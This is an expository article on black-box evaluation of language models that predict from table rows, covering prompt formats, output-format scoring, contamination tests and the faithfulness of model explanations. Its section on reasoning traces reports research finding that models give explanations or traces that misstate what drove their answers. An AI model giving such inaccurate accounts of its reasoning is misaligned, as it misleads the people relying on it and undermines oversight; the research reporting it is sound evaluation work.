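# Black-box evaluation of language models that predict from structured data

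## What is being evaluated, and with what access

Black-box evaluation means judging a system from its inputs and outputs alone. The evaluator of a language model chooses the input text and reads the output text, but does not see the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) or the computation they carry out. The evaluator also does not use the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer.

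These models predict from structured data, which consists of named fields with defined values. Each case is usually one table row, such as a loan application or a patient record. Statistical classifiers have long made such predictions after being fitted to many past cases. A language model doesn't need this fitting, so anyone who can write a prompt can get a prediction. This is much of the appeal, but it is also a worry in fields like lending. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* that lenders answer to regulators for how they reach decisions, and that a model with billions of parameters is hard to inspect.

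### From a table row to a predicted label

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past applicants, 160 of whom repaid. Each record has five fields (income, debt, missed payments, years in job and postcode) and a label, repay or default. The evaluator knows the labels but hides them from the model.

A table row records that applicant 17 earns 42,000 a year, owes 18,500, has missed two payments, has held the same job for three years and lives in postcode 5512. Language models take text, so someone must first write the row out as text, a step called serialisation. The simplest version puts each field on its own line as a name and a value ("missed payments: 2") and adds an instruction to predict whether the applicant will repay or default. The model receives this text and returns one word.

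AlMarri, Marti and colleagues did nearly this with real loans. They drew on a public file of about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, wrote out 21 fields per loan as name-and-value lines, and asked for a probability that the loan would end up "Fully Paid", with a short explanation. They dropped the borrower's address and the date of the loan because a model might know things about places, or about the economy in a given year, that are not in the table. The invented lender keeps postcode for the same reason, since it could affect the predictions without appearing in the explanations.

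Other formats are just as legitimate. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, turn every category into an integer, supply a glossary of the codes, and print many rows in one prompt, each ending in "class = ?". The model must return a list of integers, one for each row in order. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, describe a third format, used by the 2023 method TabLLM, which turns each row into natural language. They note that models are sensitive to such choices, so a score applies to a model together with its prompt format and instructions. The number of rows per prompt matters too. If one prompt contains all 200 applicants, the model can return only 198 labels or shift the labels by a row, so that applicant 17 gets applicant 18's label. Using a separate prompt for each applicant prevents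 these errors.

In zero-shot use, the prompt contains the instruction and the applicant's fields but no labelled examples, so the model has to rely on its training. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains some labelled rows, perhaps ten of the lender's applicants marked repay or default, and the evaluator scores the model on the other 190. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two settings as a sign of how much a model depends on examples and how much on what it already knew. A zero-shot prompt can still contain information about the outcomes. Li and colleagues' zero-shot template, for example, includes the share of each class. For the lender, the prompt would say that 80% of applicants repay, which the model could use to make better predictions without reading any rows.

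### What the evaluator can see

Black-box access comes in grades, and what an evaluator can test depends on which outputs the provider makes available.

| Output | For applicant 17 | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "default" | Whether the labels are valid and complete; accuracy against simple baselines; flip rate (the share of predictions that change after an edit to the input); change in accuracy after ablation (removing a field from every row and running the model again) |
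| Stated probability | "0.35 chance of repaying" | As for labels, plus whether riskier applicants get lower numbers, whether 0.35 really means 35%, and how far the number moves after an edit |
| Token probabilities | 0.38 on "repay", 0.62 on "default" | As for a stated probability, without depending on a number that the model writes out |
| Answer to a follow-up question | "Missed payments mattered most" | Checks on whether the model read a given field correctly; comparison of its stated reasons with its behaviour |

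Probabilities show small changes that labels hide. If deleting postcode moves applicant 17 from 0.35 to 0.48, the label is still "default" (with a threshold of 0.5), and an evaluator who sees only labels records no change. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues ask for probabilities partly because methods that divide a prediction among the input fields generally get more information from a number than from a label. An evaluator who gets only labels can recover some of the lost detail by repeating the query, provided that the output varies from run to run. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this for model behaviour in general. They sample 30 responses to a prompt, edit the prompt, sample again and compare how often the behaviour appears, which takes 30 times as many calls as sampling each prompt once.

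A stated probability is text that the model generates like any other. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. An evaluator can therefore read off the probabilities it assigned to "repay" and "default". These token probabilities can differ from the probability the model states.

Access to token probabilities varies by model and settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page carries a general warning that support for request settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted them as a confidence signal for classification labels could get them with reasoning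 switched off, but lost them again when they enforced a fixed output format. These are users' reports and the rules may have changed since, but it would be unwise to design an evaluation around token probabilities before checking that the model returns them.

Follow-up questions also need care, because evaluators use them to ask about different things. Li and colleagues show the model the table and ask it to rank all the fields by importance. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues open a fresh prompt that contains the task and the name of one field, but no applicant or prediction, and ask whether the field's effect is positive, negative or neutral. Karvonen and colleagues continue the conversation after the model's prediction and ask whether a specific edit would have changed it. A reply to the fresh prompt may reflect what people generally write about income and loans. Only the question from Karvonen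 and colleagues is about a particular prediction, and the evaluator can check the reply directly by making the edit.

### Three properties that can come apart

An evaluator tests for comprehension, predictive competence and decision faithfulness, in that order. Comprehension is reading the table correctly and answering in the form requested, as far as the model's behaviour shows this. Predictive competence is how well the predicted labels or probabilities match the outcomes, compared with simple baselines. Decision faithfulness is the agreement, across many cases, between the model's reliance on input fields and their stated importance. Reliance is how much the model's predictions change when someone changes or removes a field. Stated importance is the ranking or description of influential fields that the model gives when asked.

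A model can comprehend its input without predicting well or explaining its predictions accurately. For example, it might return 200 valid labels in the right order and correctly report that applicant 17 missed two payments, but get only 150 labels right. An evaluator would get 160 right by writing "repay" every time. The model might also name income as the most important field, even though deleting income changes almost none of its labels and deleting postcode changes dozens.

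A model can predict well without understanding the task or the data. For example, an evaluator asks for a 0 or a 1 for each of 200 applicants, but the model instead writes a few sentences about each one, calling some "sound" and others "risky". It also mistakes years in job for the applicant's age. When the evaluator converts the model's words into labels, 175 of the 200 are right, because they follow debt and missed payments, which provide most of the predictive information. The model also explains its predictions incorrectly, since it lists "age" as the most important factor, but removing the years-in-job column doesn't change them.

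Suppose a model mistakes the debt column for savings. It passes the applicants who owe the most and fails those who owe the least, so its predictions are worse than guessing. When prompted to rank the fields by their influence on its predictions, it puts debt first. Removing debt does change the most labels, and the rest of the ranking is also accurate. The model therefore has decision faithfulness but neither of the other two properties.

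### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the model labels applicant 17 "default" and explains that debt stands at 44% of income and that two missed payments suggest trouble ahead. This explanation is plausible because it fits what a knowledgeable reader, such as a loan officer, expects. It is faithful only if it reflects what the prediction depended on. If halving the debt and clearing the missed payments leaves the label at "default", but changing the postcode switches it to "repay", the explanation is unfaithful. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, describes the tension between plausibility and faithfulness as an old problem that language models make worse. It considers the problem serious in finance and health care, where a convincing but misleading explanation does real damage. AlMarri, Marti and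 colleagues therefore treat everything the model writes about its reasons as an unverified claim.

Because nobody knows the true cause of the prediction, Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the model does when the input changes. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was asked to explain a script containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. They proposed that the parameter names caused the error, in which case neutral names should remove it. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Explanations of this kind are experimentally testable claims about the model's behaviour, not about its internal computation.

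The same test applies to the loan table, but it needs many applicants, because a single case near the borderline may flip after almost any edit. Decision faithfulness therefore depends on whether the model's ranking of the fields matches the fields that move its predictions across 200 applicants.

### Why leave out the reasoning trace

Evaluators often can't read the model's reasoning trace to see what it did with the postcode. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement for the company's hosted models. Developers do receive the raw trace from models whose weights OpenAI has published, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is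 a guide for them.

Even a complete trace may not report what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions ("Is X bigger than Y?", "Is Y bigger than X?") and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, usually answered no when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, citing their hemispheres. It usually answered no to the reverse question too, saying that "south of" has no useful meaning between continents. Such pairs made up 13% of the total for the worst model and 0.04% for the best, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that writes a long trace before answering. The low figure is encouraging, but this method can only detect unfaithfulness that shows up as a contradiction.

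Later work gives reasons for caution that do not depend on a single error rate. Training commonly rewards a correct final answer, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this does not make the trace a valid derivation of that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge hints planted in a question. They did so less often in their visible answers than in their traces, and the measured rate of faithfulness was 69.7% or 82.6% depending on which automatic grader was used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An evaluator who has a trace may well find in it a field worth testing, but the test itself works the same way without the trace.

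### The STaDS protocol

Li and colleagues published the Structured Tabular Decision Simulations (STaDS) protocol in November 2025. It tests whether a model behaves like a dependable expert over many decisions in a field, whereas most work on faithfulness looks at one answer and the reasoning given with it. The test resembles a professional exam. Each prompt assigns a role, such as a bank credit risk analyst for one credit table, and the protocol scores comprehension, prediction and decision faithfulness together. Li and colleagues call this combination "understanding" and define it as an internal competence, which their measurements cannot establish because they all measure behaviour.

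The study covers 9 models and 15 tables. Seven of the models are open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. The other two are the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini. The tables have between 150 and about 102,000 rows and between 4 and 25 fields. Three concern consumer credit, and others cover breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes, criminal risk assessment and votes in the US Congress. A few are artificial, so the evaluator knows the rule behind them in advance.

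A model can exploit spurious correlations in a table even when each row is a self-contained case. Here each row includes a postcode, so a model that reads it can exploit a spurious correlation between postcode and default. Li and colleagues make several arguments for using tables, but they go too far in claiming that self-contained rows prevent this.

Their argument from named columns is much stronger. In a free-text case file, the fact that an applicant missed payments might appear in three places and affect the tone of a fourth. Removing it means rewriting the file, so the evaluator can't tell whether a changed prediction comes from the missing fact or the new wording. In a table, the fact is in one column, which has the same defined meaning for every applicant. The evaluator deletes that column from all 200 rows, leaves every other value unchanged, and runs the same prompt again. This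 doesn't remove all the information the column provided, because people with heavy debts tend to miss payments and the debt column is still there.

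## Choosing tables the model has not already seen

The lender's 200 records have never left its own files, so a model can't have trained on them. Published evaluations mostly use public tables, because anyone can download them and repeat the work. People have been copying the best-known tables into textbooks, tutorials and code repositories for decades, usually with the labels attached. A model that trained on those copies can answer from memory, and its accuracy is then a poor guide to how it would do on next year's applicants. This problem, in which the model's training data included the test data or its labels, is called contamination.

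Having seen a table before can greatly raise a model's score. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) showed GPT-4 a sample of 20 labelled passengers from a well-known table about the Titanic and asked whether other passengers survived. GPT-4 got 98% right, while two standard statistical classifiers, fitted to all the available training rows, got 84% and 79%. The paper attributes GPT-4's score to memorisation. On an unpublished table of pneumonia patients, GPT-4 got 81% and both classifiers got 90%.

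### Domain knowledge and remembered rows

A zero-shot test is supposed to measure a model's prior knowledge, so having such knowledge is not a fault in itself. A model can apply domain knowledge, such as the fact that missed payments often precede default, to new loan applicants, but it can't use a memorized row (income 42,000, debt 18,500, postcode 5512, outcome "default") to predict the outcome for any other applicant.

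GPT-3.5 appears to have learned the patterns in a public table of California house prices without memorising most of its rows. Bordt and colleagues gave the model the table's name and field names, with example rows only from other tables, and asked it to write new rows. The correlations between fields closely matched those in the real table, but only 0.1% of the rows it wrote were copies. Those patterns are useful knowledge about Californian housing, but a model that learned them from the test data has an advantage it wouldn't have on a new table.

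When a model correctly fills in a missing value, it is hard to tell why. The model may have memorized the row, it may have learned the patterns of that table or similar ones, or it may be good at guessing.

### Asking the model to recite the table

The earliest tests for tables looked for recitation. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in a longer paper also called *Elephants Never Forget*, relied on the fact that a public table usually circulates as a single text file with its rows in a fixed order. They used four tests:

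- **Header test:** paste in the first rows of the file and ask for the next ones.
- **Row completion:** paste in consecutive rows from a random place in the file and ask for the next row.
- **Feature completion:** give a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a passenger's name, and ask for that value.
- **First token:** run row completion, but score only the first token of the answer and compare it with guessing the most common one.

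GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six tables that were public before 2021. GPT-4 could also complete rows from random places in four of them: Titanic, a diabetes table, Wine (chemical measurements) and Iris (flower measurements). Given the first few rows of Iris, it wrote out the whole table. It seemed to have memorized only the opening rows of California housing and Adult, a table of US census records with an income label. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because data-science notebooks often print the first few rows of a table.

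A clear pass is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model cannot guess a long run of partly random values, but a fail is only weak evidence against it, because the prompt may not draw out the rows the model has memorised. With small tables, a model can also appear to have memorised rows when it has not. Many rows of Iris are near-duplicates, so a model can complete a few by luck, and Bordt and colleagues had to judge the results by hand.

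Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that these tests miss a lot of contamination. They ran the tests on six open models. No model completed a single row of Adult in 250 attempts, and the best result on Titanic was 12 out of 250. These results are surprising because both tables have been copied so widely. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 rows out of 250 and Llama-8B completed 5, but the tests have no threshold for deciding whether 5 counts as evidence of contamination. The criticism about the threshold is fair. The Adult result is less damaging to the tests, because GPT-4 had also failed on random Adult rows, and Bordt and colleagues had warned against treating a failure as evidence that a model has not seen the table.

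### Multiple-choice tests for contamination

Silvestri and colleagues replace recitation with recognition, which is easier. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Make four versions of the table. The "real" version is unchanged. The "like" version draws each column's values independently, so every column keeps its usual mix of values but the rows are no longer real. The "swapped" version exchanges each value for another by a fixed rule (high numbers become low ones, for example). The "obfuscated" version replaces field names and categories with codes such as f1 and c0.
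2. Write 400 questions for each version, with five options each, favouring rows with rare combinations of values. Half are completion questions, which hide a fifth of the fields and ask which option fills the gaps. The other half are existence questions, which show five whole rows and ask which one is in the table.
3. Answer the same questions with three simple guessers. One picks at random, and two use how common each value is in its column.
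4. Compare the model with the random guesser on the real version, using a statistical test at the 1% level. If the model does significantly better, count the table as contaminated for that model.

Adult and Titanic were reported as contaminated for all six models tested, a table of credit-card defaults for five, and Iris for four. Four other public tables and a synthetic one came out negative for every model.

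But a model can beat random guessing without remembering any rows. One sample question describes a man with a professional-school degree who works 67 hours a week, and hides his age, occupation and capital loss. Only one option gives him a professional occupation. The others put him in clerical or farming work, and two of them make him over 80. Most people would pick the professional occupation without having seen the table.

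Llama-70B correctly answered 72% of the completion questions on Adult, where chance is 20%, but it also correctly answered 57% on the "like" version, which has no real rows to remember. No model did significantly better on Adult than the guessers that use column frequencies. On the credit-card table, Llama-70B got 39% with the real field names and 68% with the names removed. Memory of the table is unlikely to explain that improvement. The model may have worked out the hidden values from other numbers in the row, as a person could calculate a missing debt from an income and a debt-to-income ratio.

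The evidence is stronger for Titanic and Iris, where several models also beat the frequency guessers. On Iris, Llama-70B scored 53% on real rows and 25% on artificial ones. Even this drop could come from general information about each species' typical size, since the questions include the species.

The synthetic table doesn't show whether a model can score well on the contamination test through domain knowledge alone. All the models scored near chance on it, as they should, but its columns have no meaning, so domain knowledge could not have helped them. A new table with ordinary field names would be a better control.

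Silvestri and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold. They regard a positive result as a sign that the model has already seen the table, and success against the frequency guessers as stronger evidence. They also say that the method can't show that a table is clean, and that it doesn't measure how much contamination raises a score. The result also depends on the settings. When they hid half the fields instead of a fifth, Qwen-14B fell from 69% to 20% on the credit-card completion questions. The multiple-choice test also misses some contamination that older tests catch. Mistral-7B recited 52 of 250 Iris rows, but the multiple-choice test classed it as uncontaminated on Iris. It makes sense to run both kinds of test, and to treat a positive from the multiple-choice one as a reason to look more closely.

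### Withholding every example of one class

Neither kind of test requires the model to give the label, which matters most in a prediction test. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) check for remembered labels directly. They remove every row of one class from a table, put the other rows and their labels in the prompt, and ask the model to label the removed rows. They then score the answers against the original labels. For the lender, the prompt would contain the 160 applicants who repaid, and the model would have to label the 40 who defaulted.

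An ordinary classifier trained only on examples labelled "repay" can only answer "repay", so it scores zero. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried eight such classifiers, and all of them scored zero. They reason that a language model that is really learning from the prompt should also score about zero, and that any correct answers must come from prior knowledge of the table.

They ran the probe on Claude Opus 4.6 with 17 public tables and two synthetic ones. The model recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer table, and largely recovered them for Wine and a table of genuine and forged banknotes. They dropped these four tables, along with four others on which no classifier could beat always giving the most common label. They used the remaining 11 for their main experiments, which tested whether the model can read columns and how its accuracy changes as columns are added.

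The reasoning works for classifiers, which can choose only among labels in their training rows, but not for language models, which can also learn about a label from the instructions. Suppose the lender's prompt says to answer "repay" or "default". All 160 examples say "repay", and the 40 applicants still to be labelled have heavy debts and several missed payments. Because these applicants look different from the examples, the model can give them the unused label, and it would then score 40 out of 40 on a table it has never seen.

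Garnelo and Czarnecki's main benchmark prompt could let a model infer a label that is missing from its examples. The prompt replaces field names with numbers so the model can't use their meaning, but it mentions both class 0 and class 1 and specifies that labels start from 0. The paper gives no separate prompt for the probe. If the probe used the same wording, a model shown only 0s could infer that 1 was also a possible label. In a table with three classes, a model shown only 0s and 2s could guess that 1 was missing.

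It is hard to tell how much this matters. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression, a simple classifier, gets 97% on Iris and 98% on Wine. The classes in these tables are therefore easy to tell apart, so a model could spot the withheld class as unusual. But GPT-4 had memorised both tables, and a newer model may well have too. For the breast cancer and banknote tables, the probe is Garnelo and Czarnecki's only evidence, and calling it "direct evidence of dataset memorisation" is too strong.

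Two changes would make the probe more convincing. The evaluator could withhold two classes at once. A model given examples of only one species of iris may detect that the other flowers are different, but it can't infer from this which of the two unused numbers belongs to which species. The evaluator could also shift and rescale every column, which changes all the familiar values but keeps the classes just as distinct. If the model still recovers the labels, it is probably not recognising rows.

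Even without these changes, the probe is a reasonable filter, because a false alarm only leads the evaluator to discard a usable table. A low score does not rule out memorization, since a model might remember the labels but follow the pattern in the prompt, where the withheld label never appears.

### What a search of the training data found

All these tests infer contamination from a model's answers. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, could search the training data directly. They studied Tabula-8B, a version of the open model Llama 3 trained further on about 4 million tables. Tabula-8B's developers released the model and this training data, and had reported that the model beat strong classifiers by 5 to 15 percentage points when given only a few labelled examples. Gorla and Puduppully retested it on 165 public tables.

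Researchers found contamination in eight of the ten tables on which Tabula-8B was most accurate. For a table about women's participation in the labour force, all 753 test rows were in the training data with their labels, under slightly different field names. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on that table. Rows from a table of Bitcoin prices appeared in up to four places each, including the closing price the model was supposed to predict.

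One task was to name the day of the week of a Peloton workout from a table that included the date. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the workouts they searched for in the training data, but they did find 844 records from unrelated tables that paired one of the dates with "Tuesday". They call this task leakage. It isn't cheating in the same sense as remembering a row, because what day a date fell on is general knowledge. But a correct answer is still no evidence that a model can predict an outcome by weighing up several fields.

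Tabula-8B also looked less impressive when compared with always giving the most common label. Its median gain over that baseline was 2.5 percentage points on tables with two classes and slightly below zero on tables with more than two. Its median gain was much larger, at 32.6 points, when the task was to place a number in one of four bands. Many of these tables contained stock prices.

To find out how much training on tables had contributed to Tabula-8B's performance, Gorla and Puduppully trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions and no tables. On the 119 tables with ordinary classes, this model averaged 58.6% and Tabula-8B averaged 63.5%. Always giving the most common label would get about 57%, so this model gained an average of 1.6 points over that baseline and Tabula-8B gained 6.5. Gorla and Puduppully describe their model as recovering 92% of Tabula-8B's performance,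 but this overstates how close the two models are, because the baseline would recover 90%. Contamination could still account for much of the difference between the models, since eight of the ten tables that contributed most to it showed signs of contamination.

The banded tables give a cleaner comparison. Gorla and Puduppully gave their control model extra practice with the four-band format, using other tables. On 14 non-financial tables, the control model then gained 6.7 points over the baseline and Tabula-8B gained 6.5. On 12 financial tables, the control model gained 48.2 points and Tabula-8B gained 66.1. So Tabula-8B was ahead only on the kind of table for which the researchers had found copies in its training data. The control model also gained a lot on the financial tables because they often include an adjusted closing price that is nearly identical to the answer.

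The study covers one fairly small model, and Gorla and Puduppully searched its training data only for the tables on which it did best, so they can't say how common contamination is among the other tables. They also didn't retrain the model without the copied rows to see how far its accuracy would fall. Even so, finding the rows and labels in the training data is better evidence of contamination than any test of a model's answers. Most evaluators can't run such a search, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data.

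### Private, new, synthetic and renamed tables

An evaluator who can't search the training data can choose a table that is unlikely to be in it. Private data is the most direct solution, and it keeps the real field names and outcomes that a test of domain knowledge needs, but other researchers can't rerun the test. The evaluator may also be unable to send patient or loan records to a hosted model, and once they are sent, depends on the provider to keep them out of future training. A registration requirement may offer some of the same protection. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised rows from a credit table that people had to register to download, although it could give the field names.

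Data newer than the model can be public, so others can check the results. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index, its typical error was 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022, which was after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% for 2022. But later models may have seen the same data. Spaceship Titanic, a table of invented data from 2022, was unfamiliar to the first versions of GPT-4, but a later version could give its field names and possible values. Outcomes can also be slow to arrive, so a lender that wants only loans made after a model's training ended may have to wait years to find out who repaid. The model must also not have web search, or it could look up the answers.

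With synthetic data, the evaluator generates new rows that the model cannot have memorised. The evaluator also knows the rule behind the labels, which helps when checking the model's explanations. But if the columns are meaningless, the test cannot measure domain knowledge, and a zero-shot prompt gives the model no basis for a prediction. Realistic field names let the model use domain knowledge, but the evaluator then has to decide whether the invented rule should agree with that knowledge. If missed payments make default less likely in the synthetic table, for example, a model that reasons sensibly from domain knowledge will do badly.

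Renaming fields is easy and works with any public table, but it is the weakest protection. Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Titanic table in four formats. It scored 96% on the original and 82% after they changed some digits and disguised the passengers' names. It scored 80% when they also reworded the field names and categories without changing their meaning, and 65% with meaningless field names and rescaled numbers. The first drop suggests memory, because the changes barely affected the prediction problem. The last drop is not evidence of memory, because GPT-4 also fell from 77% to 57% at the same step on a table of 2022 census records, which it can't have memorised. Removing the meaning from a table prevents the model from using domain knowledge as well as memory. If the fields are renamed but keep their meaning, most of the numbers are still recognisable, and the training data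 may already contain copies under other names, as it did for Tabula-8B.

Private or new data with its real field names is the best choice for a zero-shot test of domain knowledge. Synthetic tables are a useful addition when the evaluator needs the ground truth about which fields matter.

The STaDS study by Li and colleagues uses mostly public tables, so its high scores may partly reflect memory. Memory may also explain part of any lead its commercial models have over its small open ones, since Silvestri and colleagues generally found stronger signs of contamination in larger models. It could also distort the study's measure of reliance, because a model that recognises a row may recall the label even after the evaluator has removed a field. These problems come from the tables rather than the protocol, so the lender can apply the same scoring to its own 200 applicants.

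## Testing whether the model read the table and the instructions

A model that understands the table and the instructions can return answers in the requested form, find the right values in the table, and give the same answer when the evaluator writes the same information differently. Each ability needs its own test, because a model can have one without the others. For example, a model that answers "repay" for all 200 applicants has followed the format but may not have read any of the rows.

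### Answers in the requested form

Li and colleagues use three numbers to measure how well a model keeps to the STaDS output format of one valid label per row:

- **Len-F1** compares the number of labels the model returns with the number wanted. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the returned labels that fit within the requested length, and the share of the requested length that the model filled. This works out as twice the smaller number divided by the sum of the two numbers, so it equals 1 only when they match.
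- **Unknown-label rate** is the share of returned labels that are not valid, such as a 2 when the only labels are 0 and 1.
- **Penalised accuracy** is accuracy (the share of correct labels) minus two penalties. One is a weight times (1 − Len-F1), and the other is a weight times the unknown-label rate. Li and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

Suppose the lender sends ten applicants in one prompt and the model returns 12 labels. One of the 12 is "unsure", which isn't a valid label, and seven of the first ten are correct. The evaluator ignores the two extra labels when calculating accuracy, which is therefore 0.7. The other numbers are:

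- Len-F1 = (2 × 10) ÷ (10 + 12) = 0.909
- Unknown-label rate = 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083
- Penalised accuracy = 0.7 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.909) − 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.613

The weights are arbitrary. Setting both to 1 would give 0.526, so penalised accuracy is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the numbers that go into it.

A more serious problem is that this method matches labels to rows by position. Suppose the true labels for ten rows alternate, starting 0, 1, 0, and the model skips the first row but labels the other nine correctly. Its list then begins 1, 0, 1. The evaluator compares the first label in the list with row 1, the second with row 2, and so on. Every comparison fails, so accuracy is zero even though nine rows were labelled correctly. Len-F1 is 18 ÷ 19, or 0.947, so someone who saw only that score would think almost nothing had gone wrong.

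A slipped row is even harder to notice in the lender's table. If 80% of applicants repay and the rows are in random order, a perfect list of labels shifted by one row would still be about 68% right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An evaluator would probably conclude that the model is a poor predictor.

The remedy is to give every row an ID and ask the model to return it with the label, for example "K482: repay". The evaluator can then match labels to applicants in any order, and count missing, repeated and invented IDs. Arbitrary IDs are safer than row numbers, which a model can confuse with labels. In one answer printed by Li and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model returned what look like row numbers (1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10) for a breast cancer table whose only labels are 0 and 1.

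### What STaDS found about format

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing to format penalties on most tables, while small open models such as Llama3-8B lost about 5% to 40%. But on a table of criminal risk assessments, Gemini's Len-F1 was only 0.510, which reduced its accuracy without examples from 0.816 to 0.571 after the penalty.

GPT-4.1-mini did much better on format when the prompt contained labelled examples. On the breast cancer table, its Len-F1 rose from 0.238 to 1.000. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that examples help a model follow instructions. But their few-shot prompts use 80% of the rows as examples, so the model has only the remaining 20% to label. The shorter list alone could explain the improvement. A fair comparison would require the same number of labels in both settings.

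A model can also get a perfect format score without learning anything from the rows. Given examples from the breast cancer table, Gemma-1B returned the right number of labels, all valid, but gave every patient the same one. Its penalised accuracy was 0.714, only slightly below GPT-4.1-mini's 0.732.

Another weakness of the format results is that a different model cleaned the outputs before scoring. Li and colleagues passed every answer to a model they call GPT-4-mini, which was told to extract the labels and ignore other text. This hides some violations, since a model that surrounds its list with explanations breaks the instructions but may still get full marks. Cleaning can also introduce errors. One answer from Qwen3-8B copies out whole rows of integer codes with a label at the end of each, and the cleaning model has to pick out only the labels. It could also drop or repeat a few labels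 in a list of several hundred. The scores therefore depend on both the tested model and the cleaning model. A better approach is to run a simple, fixed parser on the raw output first and report any cleaned results separately.

Some published figures also do not match the definitions. On the Adult census table, Llama3-3B has a Len-F1 of 0.020, which is consistent with returning a single label for 100 rows. By the definition, accuracy on one label must be 0 or 1, but the reported accuracy is 0.010, or one correct label out of 100 rows. Counting missing answers as wrong is arguably the better rule, but Len-F1 already penalises them, so they are penalised twice. The reported penalised accuracy is also 0 where the formula gives a negative number.

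Li and colleagues also check whether a model names every field when they ask it to rank them. Qwen3-8B named only 44% of the fields in Adult, which they count as a failure to follow instructions. This is a little harsh, because they ask for all the fields in one part of the prompt but in another ask for "the most important" ones and let the model choose how many.

### Finding values in the table

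The simplest reading test is to ask for a value, such as how much applicant 17 owes. The evaluator can then change the debt from 18,500 to 23,700 and ask again, to check that the model isn't guessing or remembering. These questions should use the same layout and number of rows as the prediction prompt, since a model that reads a single row correctly may take a value from the wrong row in a table of 200. But a question about debt directs the model to the debt column, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model read that column when it was predicting.

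Garnelo and Czarnecki used the prediction task itself to test whether a model read the table. They added the correct label to every row as an extra column, including the rows that the model had to label, and hid it among up to 60 other columns. The model only had to find the column that matched the labels in the example rows and copy its values for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum for most table widths, with no clear decline as the tables got wider.

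This counts against a common explanation for why language models predict badly from tables, which is that they cannot read columns. The prompt presents the table as comma-separated text, one row after another, so the values in a column are far apart. If this prevented the model from reading columns, it should have failed even when the prompt contained the answer.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested two other explanations. One is that models have trouble with long numbers, which they break into several tokens. Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to accuracy. The other is that a model does worse when it has to label many rows at once. They split the test rows across one, two or four prompts, always with the same examples. Average accuracy was 64.3%, 63.4% and 63.1% respectively, so smaller batches didn't help. They didn't try one row per prompt, and their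 tables were small, so the result may not hold for a list of several hundred applicants.

### Reading columns and combining them

Copying a label requires only one column, but predicting default may require several. Garnelo and Czarnecki isolated this difference by varying how many columns the model had to use. They replaced the columns of 31 tables with varying numbers of new ones, each a random weighted mixture of all the originals. With more columns, eight standard classifiers did equally well or better, but the language model did worse. With about 16 columns, it was no better on most tables than always giving the most common label.

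Mixing columns can lose information when there are only a few new ones, so they repeated the test with artificial data. Each case had two numbers, which they mixed in different proportions to make 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns containing the same information. The classifiers again held steady or improved, while the language model's accuracy fell quickly.

Together, these tests help locate a failure. If a model can't find the hidden label, its bad predictions may come from misreading the table. If it finds the label among 60 columns but does worse as the mixtures get wider, it can read the columns but has trouble combining them, for reasons Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know.

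A language model may still be able to handle 16 ordinary fields. The mixtures have no meaningful names, so the model can't use domain knowledge, and each contains a little of every original column, so there may be no single useful mixture to pick out. In the lender's table, by contrast, a model could do fairly well with missed payments alone. The main results also come from one model, with only an initial check on a Qwen model.

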